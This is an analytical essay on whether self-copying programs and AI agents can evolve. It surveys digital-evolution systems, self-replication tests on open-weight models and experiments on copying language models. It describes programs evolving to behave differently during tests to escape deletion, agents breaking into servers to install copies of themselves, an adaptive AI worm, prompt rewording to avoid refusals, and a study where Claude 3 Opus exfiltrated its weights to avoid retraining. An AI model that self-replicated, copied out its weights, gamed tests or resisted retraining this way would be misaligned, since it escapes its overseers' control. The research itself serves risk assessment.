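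The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and the programs took turns on the processor. On Ray's laptop, about 375 copies filled 80% of the memory in about two minutes. A routine that Ray called the reaper then began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back, so the reaper usually deleted the oldest first. But a program could move forward when it executed an instruction that caused an error, so faulty programs tended to be deleted at a younger age.

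Ray also made copying unreliable. The system flipped one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so a copy of the 80-instruction ancestor had roughly a 92% to 97% chance of being free of copying errors. The system also flipped bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate, and instructions occasionally executed incorrectly.

Nobody scored the programs or chose which to keep, but Ray's settings still influenced the direction of selection. When every program got the same number of steps per turn, short programs spread because they finished copying themselves sooner. Selection favoured length if long programs got disproportionately more steps, and in one such run the programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

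### Parasites and resistance to them

In Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single flipped bit could produce one kind. The ancestor used short patterns to mark the start of its copying routine and the end of the whole program, and the mutation turned the first pattern into the second. The mutant then calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only its first 45. Its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. However, Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the offspring used the copying routine of any full-length neighbour within reach.

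The parasite had less than 60% as much code to copy as its hosts, so it outcompeted them when short programs had the advantage. Once hosts became scarce, many parasites could not find a copying routine and made errors, so the reaper removed them and the hosts recovered. Other programs then evolved that exploited or resisted the parasites.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
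| Ancestor | 80 | Used its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Used its own routine, and the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| New parasite | 51 | Got round the resistance and coexisted with the 79-instruction host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Used its own routine, and made parasites that ran it copy the hyper-parasite instead of themselves |
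| Social program | 61 | Could reproduce only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and took control when one handed over to the next |

Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that this sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or less than a day on the larger computers he used.

Tierra supports the part of premise 5 about acquiring resources. Hyper-parasites spread by taking processor time from parasites, which Ray had not designed them to do. Tierra is a poorer test of the part about resisting removal, because the reaper was part of the simulated operating system, which the programs could not alter. They could only postpone deletion by running correctly.

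### How Avida differs

In 1992 Chris Adami tried to make Tierra's programs evolve solutions to mathematical problems. A program whose output happened to be the sum of two of its inputs, for instance, received extra processor time, which it could use to copy itself faster. The experiments worked, but Tierra was awkward to configure and measure, so in 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began a new system, which Ofria and Wilke describe in detail in *Avida*.

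Each program in Avida has its own simulated computer, and the programs effectively run at the same time. A new copy typically replaces another member of the population at random. Experimenters partly direct selection by choosing which calculations earn extra processor time. But each program must still copy itself, and selection also favours anything else that helps it do so. Researchers can take out a single program and study it in a separate test environment.

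Ofria and Wilke ran a population of 10,000 Avida programs through 20,000 generations a day on a desktop computer, whereas a similar experiment with bacteria took more than a decade.

Adaptation in both systems comes in bursts. Discover (2005) describes colonies of bacteria that evolve in sudden jerks, separated by hundreds of generations of little change, and similar patterns in Avida. In Ray's longest runs, the programs stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then grew to between 400 and 800 within one or two million more. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a population has finished adapting. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after a burst in which their programs grew much longer, probably because almost every copy then contained an error.

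### Programs that behaved differently when tested

Ofria once used Avida to study how programs become robust to harmful mutations. Avida rewarded programs for calculations with extra processor time, which interfered with the study because it let them copy themselves faster whether or not they were robust. He decided to block every mutation that increased a program's copying rate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the result.

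Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. This rule should have kept copying rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to climb.

The cause was the input numbers that programs use in their calculations. These varied at random in the population, but Ofria had used the same ones in every test. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers. Because their measured copying rate was zero, the system did not remove them. In the population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

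This behavior can evolve without any intention. Suppose a mutation makes a program stop when it receives the test's numbers and changes nothing else. The program gains no immediate advantage. But if a descendant then acquires a mutation that speeds up copying, it passes the test, while without the stopping trait, the same mutation would get it deleted. The stopping trait therefore spreads along with the faster copying.

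Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then copy itself faster in the population. Since the system tested only new mutants, exact copies of that program did not have to pass again.

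Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Programs could no longer escape deletion by behaving differently in a separate test, because Ofria now judged them by how fast they copied themselves in the population.

The account gives no figures for how many generations each step took. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the anecdotes cannot show how often such things happen. But the case shows that a test that decides which variants survive can favour variants that behave differently during the test. A hosting firm that screened agents under fixed conditions and deleted those that copied themselves too quickly would create a similar pressure. The firm could use Ofria's solution on its own machines, but not on computers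 where it cannot observe or delete the agents.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. *Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, starts with random code instead. In several simple programming languages, self-copying programs tended to arise as random programs interacted and modified themselves, although the researchers set no goal. This happened even without random mutation. Self-copying programs did not appear in one minimal language, although they are possible in it.

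The interactions turned out to matter less than this suggested. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) repeatedly joined two 64-byte strings in a very small language, ran them as one program and separated them again. The first self-copying program appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating strings at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when about half of the bytes were working instructions. A self-copying program can therefore arise by chance quite easily in a suitable language. Interaction was still necessary for it to take over the population, because it needs other programs to copy itself onto.

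In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues rewarded programs for doing something besides copying themselves. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor that they simulated. They divided the programs among 32 regions and gave each region a formula to calculate, such as *n*² + *n*. In each round, the system altered a few programs at random, tested programs on three inputs and ran some of them in pairs. A correct program had up to a 100% chance of running with its partner, compared with 30% for the others, but it spread only if its own code copied it over the partner.

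The study has four main findings:

1. Copying and calculation evolved together, in the same programs, from random bytes.
2. Rewarding calculation changed how the programs copied themselves. The earliest self-copying programs used all 32 bytes for copying. Later ones used a block-copy instruction that needs only a few bytes, which left room for calculation, and they took over sooner when calculation brought a reward.
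3. When long running times in the test carried a penalty, programs evolved to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some halted during the test but not when paired with another program.
4. Programs solved the harder formulas only if regions occasionally mixed. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy formulas served as starting points for harder ones. Fully separate regions solved only the simplest formulas.

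The programs that halted only during the test relied on one of the processor's registers, a storage slot for a single number. During the test, the register held the input, which was usually not zero, but when programs ran in pairs it always held zero. By halting only when the number was not zero, a program kept its test short and could still copy itself afterwards. Ofria's programs avoided deletion by behaving differently in the test, but these programs gained only a smaller penalty. So selection can make programs behave differently in a test even when nobody is trying to remove anything.

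Cicala and colleagues also disabled the block-copy instruction and two close relatives. The programs instead evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time, but it took over much more slowly. Without the reward for calculation, the loop still had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

In another variant, the researchers' software copied the programs, and the programs solved more of the hard formulas because they no longer needed any of their 32 bytes for reproduction. Agents that people copy have a similar advantage over agents that must copy themselves.

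### From tiny programs to ordinary software

Ray doubted that programs could evolve much in ordinary machine code, which he called "brittle" because almost any random change would produce a program that did not work. Tierra's language therefore has only 32 instructions, and programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Avida goes further, since each instruction has a defined effect wherever it appears and no sequence is invalid. The Z80 experiments used the machine code of a real processor, but they too had a safeguard, which wrapped any address outside the 64 bytes of memory round to one inside.

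In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how brittle ordinary software is by randomly deleting, duplicating or swapping pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the versions with a single change still passed all of the program's tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. If each change had the same independent chance of being harmless, only about one version in 22,000 would still pass after ten changes.

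Selection improves these odds by removing broken versions after every change. Schulte and colleagues did this with a small sorting program and got working versions 250 changes away from the original. The later versions also tolerated further changes better. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 harmless variants of each. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug.

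Ordinary software can thus evolve when something else copies and tests it. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs in this way. When researchers limited how much processor time the repaired programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. A program that has to copy itself is more fragile, because a change that breaks its copying routine ends its line of descent even if everything else still works.

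Agents based on language models don't have to depend on random changes. People fine-tune them, and a model can rewrite its own instructions or software, so more of the variants may work. Ray's argument about brittleness is therefore a weak reason to expect such agents not to adapt, though whether a lineage evolves depends on what each copy inherits. An agent can also use much more information to tell a test from normal running than Ofria's programs, which had only a few numbers.

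Generation time is a more important difference. If an agent needed a day to set up a copy that could itself reproduce, the 20,000 generations that Avida completes in a day would take about 55 years. Some adaptations need far fewer generations, as the parasite that arose from one flipped bit shows. But the longer series of adaptations in Tierra and Avida, in which programs repeatedly adapted to each other or to an experimenter, depended on fast reproduction that would be hard for agents to match.

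## Tests of whether open-weight models can copy themselves

A program in Tierra reproduced by copying 80 instructions into free memory on the same computer. To reproduce, an open-weight agent must get access to another computer, move tens of gigabytes of weights there, install the software that runs them and start the new copy with instructions. Premise 1, that copies multiply, already holds because people download models, but a population can only go feral if agents can do all this without help. Researchers first tested single skills, or agents that already had access to the target machine. In 2026 they began to test the whole sequence.

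### Early tests with help

In work that began in 2024, Pan and colleagues gave agents direct access to the machine they were to copy themselves to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts under these conditions. *SOCK* (2025), a set of replication tests, distinguishes copying a file on one machine from copying it to a neighbouring machine, which is harder and more dangerous. Eight leading models completed 26 of its 40 combinations of model and task.

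In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into four skills: acquiring resources, getting hold of a model's weights, running copies on new computers and keeping access to those computers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models did well at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies on those computers and keep them running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the results, cautioned that a model could pass every separate test and still fail to replicate. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of eight steps has only a 43% chance of completing all eight.

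### Palisade's break-in tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the full sequence. They used one physical machine to simulate two computers on an isolated network. One ran the agent and the other ran a vulnerable web server. A single prompt told the agent to break into the server, obtain login details and install a complete copy of itself, including the weights and the software that lets the model act as an agent. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

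Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot send out their own weights, so Air and colleagues had these models install Qwen3.5-122B instead. (The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions.) The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
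| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
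| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these figures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was only 7%.

Newer models did better in every family. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The rise from 0% to 13% between the two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters could be due to chance, because there were few attempts. Most of Claude's improvement was in installation. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every attempt but rarely got a copy running afterwards. Air and colleagues say that agents typically failed at this stage because they ran out of room for text or because a transfer timed out. Better software around the model might fix both problems without changing the weights.

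Open-weight models may have since caught up with Opus 4.6. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has similar cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 might still score differently on Palisade's test, which also depends on installing a copy of the model.

A copy that can't copy itself ends its lineage, so Air and colleagues also tested later generations. They saved the state of a successful copy, started it again and gave it a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, because the copies failed more often at installing a working copy. They were still able to break in, taking full control of the second and third servers in 94% and 96% of attempts, compared with 64% for the original agent at the first.

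If each agent had only one try, success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% would produce a chain of three copies about once in a thousand attempts. But an agent can try many times, so its fitness is the number of attempts it makes multiplied by the chance that an attempt yields a working copy. At 6%, a lineage grows if each copy makes at least 17 attempts before someone stops it. At 33%, four are enough. This assumes that the lineage doesn't run out of vulnerable servers.

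Air and colleagues also tested a chain of copies across separate rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed a copy there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation, without human help. The researchers then ended the experiment. At that pace, the 20,000 generations that Avida completes in a day would take about two years.

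The experiment made this speed possible by removing some of the work. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with a graphics processor (GPU) powerful enough to run a large model. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main obstacle.

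### A worm that found its own targets

A later experiment included the search. It used a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws that those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each computer. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had put common security flaws in every machine.

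Guan and colleagues repeated the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, so each generation along the longest lines of descent took an average of no more than about 33 hours. That is much slower than Palisade's chain, but probably a better guide to how fast an agent spreads when nobody tells it where to go next.

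The worm installed the model's weights along with its other software only on machines with a GPU. On weaker machines it installed just the software, which sent prompts to a copy with a GPU. So a population of 20 worms might contain only a few copies of the weights, and a worm on a weaker machine could not plan new attacks if it lost contact with all of them.

The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. It therefore did not need new weights or a useful mutation to use new information. In Tierra, by contrast, programs could get around a host's resistance only after their code changed.

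### Small models on household devices

Palisade's agents and the worm both depended on GPUs, which most computers on the internet don't have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman examine whether an agent could spread through cheap connected devices instead. They think a population of such agents would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

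*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) first tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. The test split a version of Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory for the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so an agent would need about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

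Zhou and Freeman ran a separate test of spreading on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An agent on one of them had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

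Zhou and Freeman forecast from the past rate of improvement that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. They expect that a population on such devices might take days to double. If it doubled every three days and vulnerable devices did not run out, one infected device would become a million in about two months.

Nolan quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread and that the target devices required no login. Other critics, cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), point out that the model controlling the process ran elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism. According to Saxton, they treat the results as an upper bound because the devices required no login, and they say, "We don't yet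 have a full rogue replicator".

The objection about where the model ran matters most for premise 1. If a large model on a powerful computer installs small models on eight devices, the population grows only while the large model keeps working. The small models would have to install further copies themselves to form a lineage. Palisade's agents did this on servers with GPUs, so premise 1 holds for copying by agents there, at least against weak targets, but it remains a forecast for household devices.

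Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 by the end of the year, it may not fit on one device. Saxton ran a Google model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, but when he asked it to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command instead of refusing. A version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the computer had free. His test used only six prompts, but it suggests that a model small enough to run quickly on such a device may be too unreliable to complete a long installation. A more capable model has to run slowly across many devices that all stay connected.

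### Willingness, defenders, costs and inheritance

People told Palisade's and Anthropic's agents to spread, and built the worm to do the same. Evidence on whether agents replicate unprompted is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of computers and came under operational pressure. In a study by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. But Air and colleagues also report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

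This matters less for open-weight models than for models that only their developers can run, because any user can write an instruction to replicate into the system prompt. Palisade's chain shows that an agent can pass such an instruction to its copies.

The tests give little evidence about how long copies would survive once people tried to remove them. Palisade's servers had no intrusion-detection software, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. Copying a large model is conspicuous because it involves big file transfers and heavy GPU use, but Air and colleagues note that many businesses do both every day. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that needs an hour to copy itself could make many attempts in that time.

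None of these populations had to pay for its computers either. The worm used its victims' machines, so each new copy cost the attacker nothing. Air and colleagues put the rent for a computer that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An agent that paid for its own computers would have to earn that much for each copy it kept running.

The copies also differed very little in anything their descendants could inherit. Palisade's agents copied weight files without altering them, and as Hintze points out, a perfect copy does not evolve. The copies had different startup scripts and folders, but these depended on how each agent happened to install the copy. In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending its own. This made no difference in the experiment because the two files were the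 same, but if a fine-tuned agent downloaded the original model, its offspring would not inherit the fine-tuning.

Differences between prompts could matter sooner. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78% of runs at the third server, and Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could prevent refusals. A lineage whose prompt never led to refusals would produce about 4.5 times as many copies from the same number of runs as one whose prompt led to refusals at that rate, if their attempts otherwise succeeded equally often. This would be a selection advantage of 3.5.

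Zhou and Freeman's small models could also pass on what they had learned. Nolan reports that when the models left notes for later copies, the success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Inherited learning can explain this rise without selection. But if copies in different places wrote different notes, and some notes helped more than others, selection could act on the notes even if the weight files were identical.

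## Which ways of copying a language model allow it to evolve

Palisade's agents and the worm copied weight files without changing them, but other ways of copying a model introduce differences. In experiments from November 2026, Hintze examined whether these methods produce working offspring, heritable variation and lasting adaptation.

| Way of copying | What the offspring inherits | Where differences come from | Cost of one copy |
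|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | There are none | Copying a file |
| Retraining from a "genome" | A text that contains a training program | Errors the parent makes in writing out the text | Training a small model |
| Mutating the weights | The weights, with a few changed | Random changes | Copying a file |
| Teaching | The genome text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the text | Days of GPU time |
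| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training examples | Changes to the examples | One round of fine-tuning |

Hintze tested three ways of copying a model, which were retraining, mutating the weights and teaching, and discussed copying plus fine-tuning without testing it. Outside the teaching experiment, the models had only about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, because training a large model from scratch for every offspring would cost too much.

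### Retraining from an inherited text

In this mode the offspring inherits no weights. It inherits a text of a few thousand characters, the genome, and each generation takes four steps:

1. Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the genome as a Python program, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer sets up a small network with random weights and trains it on the genome until it can recite the text.
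3. The box gives the new model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records what it writes, picking each character at random according to the probabilities the model assigns.
4. The recorded text becomes the genome of an offspring, and the cycle starts again.

The mathematician John von Neumann planned a self-reproducing machine that would build its offspring by following a description of itself, then copy that description into the offspring.

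Mutations are the errors in step 3. A poorly trained model often predicts the next character with low confidence, so its training settings largely determine how accurately it copies. The box never edits a genome, and it prevents an offspring from taking its parent's weight file.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome. It consisted almost entirely of program code, so every copying error was fatal. For example, one offspring saved its model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", and the box could not find it.

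Selection needs errors that do less damage. Hintze therefore used a second genome that kept its training settings in 48 short lines of arithmetic. An error in one of these lines could change a setting slightly but not crash the program. Hintze deliberately started with poor settings, so only about 5.5% of offspring were exact copies.

A hundred of these models then competed, each with the same computing budget *B*. A model spent part of its budget, *C*, on its own training and a fixed amount *R* on each offspring, so the number of offspring was

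*k* = max(0, ⌊(*B* − *C*)/*R*⌋),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The budget was 40 trillion arithmetic operations and each offspring cost one trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. A model that spent its whole budget on training had none. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation.

Nobody scored the models, so the selection was undirected, although the experimenter set the budget and the prices. A model could gain by spending less on training, which let it have more offspring, or by copying itself more accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

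The population nearly failed. In the first three generations after the ancestor's, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce, but by generation 16 average copy fidelity had reached 92%.

Two mutations account for the rise. Each deleted the line break between two lines of arithmetic, so the trainer could not parse them and skipped both. The first mutation, in generation 2, made the network slightly larger. The model with this mutation produced 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, while the ancestor produced 2 among 24. The second, in generation 3, raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The model with that mutation produced 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. All 88 models that could still reproduce in the last generation carried both mutations.

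These counts come from single models, so they give only a rough idea of how strong selection was. If only exact copies count as working offspring, the second mutation raised the number of working offspring from 12 to 21, a selection advantage of 0.75. At that rate, the ratio of models with this mutation to their immediate predecessors grows tenfold in about four generations.

In an earlier population, Hintze had the box choose parents in proportion to how little they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with ruined settings barely trained, and in generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Under the budget rule, the same mutant would have had many offspring, but its line would have disappeared because none of them could reproduce.

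### What selection keeps and what it loses

To test whether the models could also adapt to a task other than copying themselves, Hintze added a line of 64 letters to the genome. The line controlled a catcher in a simple game, where it had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The catcher's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so it could not tell the two sizes apart from a single reading and had to remember what it had seen. Each letter specified how to move and what to remember for one combination of sensor readings and memory. A random set of letters got about 47% of the 80 trials right, and the best possible set that didn't use memory got 77.5%.

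A well-trained model would copy these letters almost perfectly and so rarely produce new ones. The trainer therefore showed the model eight versions of the genome, each with some of the 64 letters changed at random. The model learned to copy the rest of the text faithfully but change about four of the letters in each offspring.

At each step, the box scored 20 offspring on the game and continued with the best one that could reproduce. The lineage beat the best memoryless score within 8 steps and handled all 80 trials correctly at step 107, after 75 minutes on one GPU. Selection was directed, because the game score decided which offspring continued. An ordinary program that mutated the same 64 letters improved about as fast, so the improvement did not come from the language model's insight into the game.

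This was possible because the variation was separate from the copying machinery. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that damage to the core of von Neumann's machine leaves it unable to reproduce, but a change to an extra module passes to offspring that still work. The 64 letters were such a module. An agent's system prompt could play a similar role, because the owner or the agent can change much of it without altering the weights or the software that copies them.

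Text that did not affect selection slowly decayed. In a lineage that Hintze selected for accurate copying that used few resources, the genome also carried an abridged short story, which shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters in 300 steps and lost its title. Another lineage carried 100 facts, of which 26 had changed after 300 steps, and its model could then answer 84 of the 100 questions. Even the copying machinery decayed in the game-playing lineage, where selection depended only on the score. An error at step 2 doubled the resources needed to make a copy, and one at step 97 left the lineage unable to write three of the twelve letters it used.

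The lineage with the story also reduced the resources needed for each copy by a factor of more than 20,000. In the process it lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate distant parts of a text but isn't needed to recite a single text.

If agents were copied with errors, a restraint that had no effect on copying might decay as the story did. A restraint that made copying take more resources could disappear faster. Copying weight files exactly protects against decay from copying errors, since it preserves even traits that nobody selects for.

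### Mutating the weights

Retraining takes a lot of computation because every offspring has to learn everything again. Hintze therefore tried letting the offspring inherit its parent's weights with a few random changes. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a text of about 2,000 characters, which contained letters for the same block-catching game and a program that copied and mutated the weights. The offspring inherited only the weights and then wrote its own text.

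The experiments followed 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Each population had 100 models and ran for up to 5,000 generations. Every extra trial that a model handled correctly raised its expected number of offspring by 20%, a selection advantage of 0.2. The ancestor handled half the trials correctly.

| Chance that a weight changes | Average changes per copy | Average final score | Best score of any population | Models able to reproduce at the end |
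|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% | 75 populations died out |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59% | 73% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% | 75% |

Scores rose a little and then stalled. No population came near the perfect score that the retrained lineage had reached in 107 steps. Meanwhile, the share of models that could reproduce fell from about 90%, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, 75 populations died out, half of them before about generation 1,330. Another 12 died out at the second-highest rate.

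Biologists call this mutational meltdown, a build-up of harmful mutations that lowers fitness until the population dies out (Lansch-Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues, 2022, *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*). In Hintze's models, about 70% of the text was program code, so a change in the weights that altered the text was more likely to damage the code than to improve the game.

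Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction because they stopped mutating. Their models began writing the characters "#0" in the middle of the line of code that altered the weights. Python ignores the rest of a line after a "#", so the program copied the weights without changing them. This change arose independently in all 12 populations.

Exact copying spreads because none of the offspring are broken mutants. It has a selection advantage of *m*/(1 − *m*) over an otherwise equal rival if mutation breaks a fraction *m* of the rival's offspring. When mutation breaks one offspring in ten, the advantage is about 0.11. Hintze tried to prevent the freeze by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations in that experiment died out.

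Random changes may improve large models more often than small ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random amounts to the weights of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Few of the altered small models improved, but a substantial fraction of the altered large ones did. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, picking the best versions from many random ones and letting them vote on answers worked about as well as standard training methods. Some of the improvement came from better formatted answers.

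The benefit of random changes depends on the skill. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes per model at several sizes. Some of these changes improved performance on school mathematics problems in 12 of 18 models. None improved any model on the three behaviours that tolerated the least change in the weights.

Mutation could therefore give a large agent useful variation more often than it did in Hintze's tiny models. But Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improved performance on one task tended to worsen it on others, and they did not test whether an altered model could still reproduce. An agent that became better at earning money but worse at installing copies of itself might leave fewer descendants.

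A capable model might also choose its own changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model access to its weights and its marked answers to practice problems. The model could edit the weights and test the result, but could not use ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. In a session without this check, a 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

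Foresight and testing can avoid much of the damage that blind mutation does. But each session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not show whether improvements can build up over generations.

### Teaching a child from the parent's output

A genome can contain everything a tiny model needs to learn, but a useful language model needs far too much training data to fit in one. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained models, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze fine-tuned its base version to recite a genome of 14,258 characters. When the box ran this genome, the parent generated a lot of text, and a new network with random weights learned to predict each next token as the parent would.

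The largest child learned from about two billion tokens of its parent's text.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that worked | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that worked | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard programming tasks that worked | 34% | 0% |

Across seven standard benchmarks, the child kept about 36% of the parent's margin over random guessing. It copied the genome much better. Of 16 offspring genomes that the box sampled from it, 13 worked and 11 of those were exact copies. A lineage like this could pass on the instructions for reproducing while losing most of the abilities that made the ancestor useful.

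Making this child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Renting an H200 for two days costs $100 to $200. Hintze estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days and have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge. Making a population of 100 such children on one RTX 5090 would take about four and a half years.

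More training might not close the gap. The curve that best fits the benchmark results levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, though a straight line fits almost as well. The experiment also provides little evidence about later generations, because the one grandchild learned from only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring.

The child kept about half of the facts its parent was surest of and a quarter of the others. This resembles model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output lose rare knowledge first. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats the process as genetic drift. If a child learns from *n* samples of its parent's output, something rare may be missing from the sample by chance, and the child then has nothing to learn it from. In the simplest version of the model, diversity shrinks by an average factor of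 1 − 1/*n* per generation. (Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ.)

Real neural networks can lose diversity faster. Gilestro trained an image generator on 30 kinds of handwritten digits, then trained each new generator only on images produced by the previous one. Within 15 generations, only one kind remained. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's training data, all 30 kinds survived.

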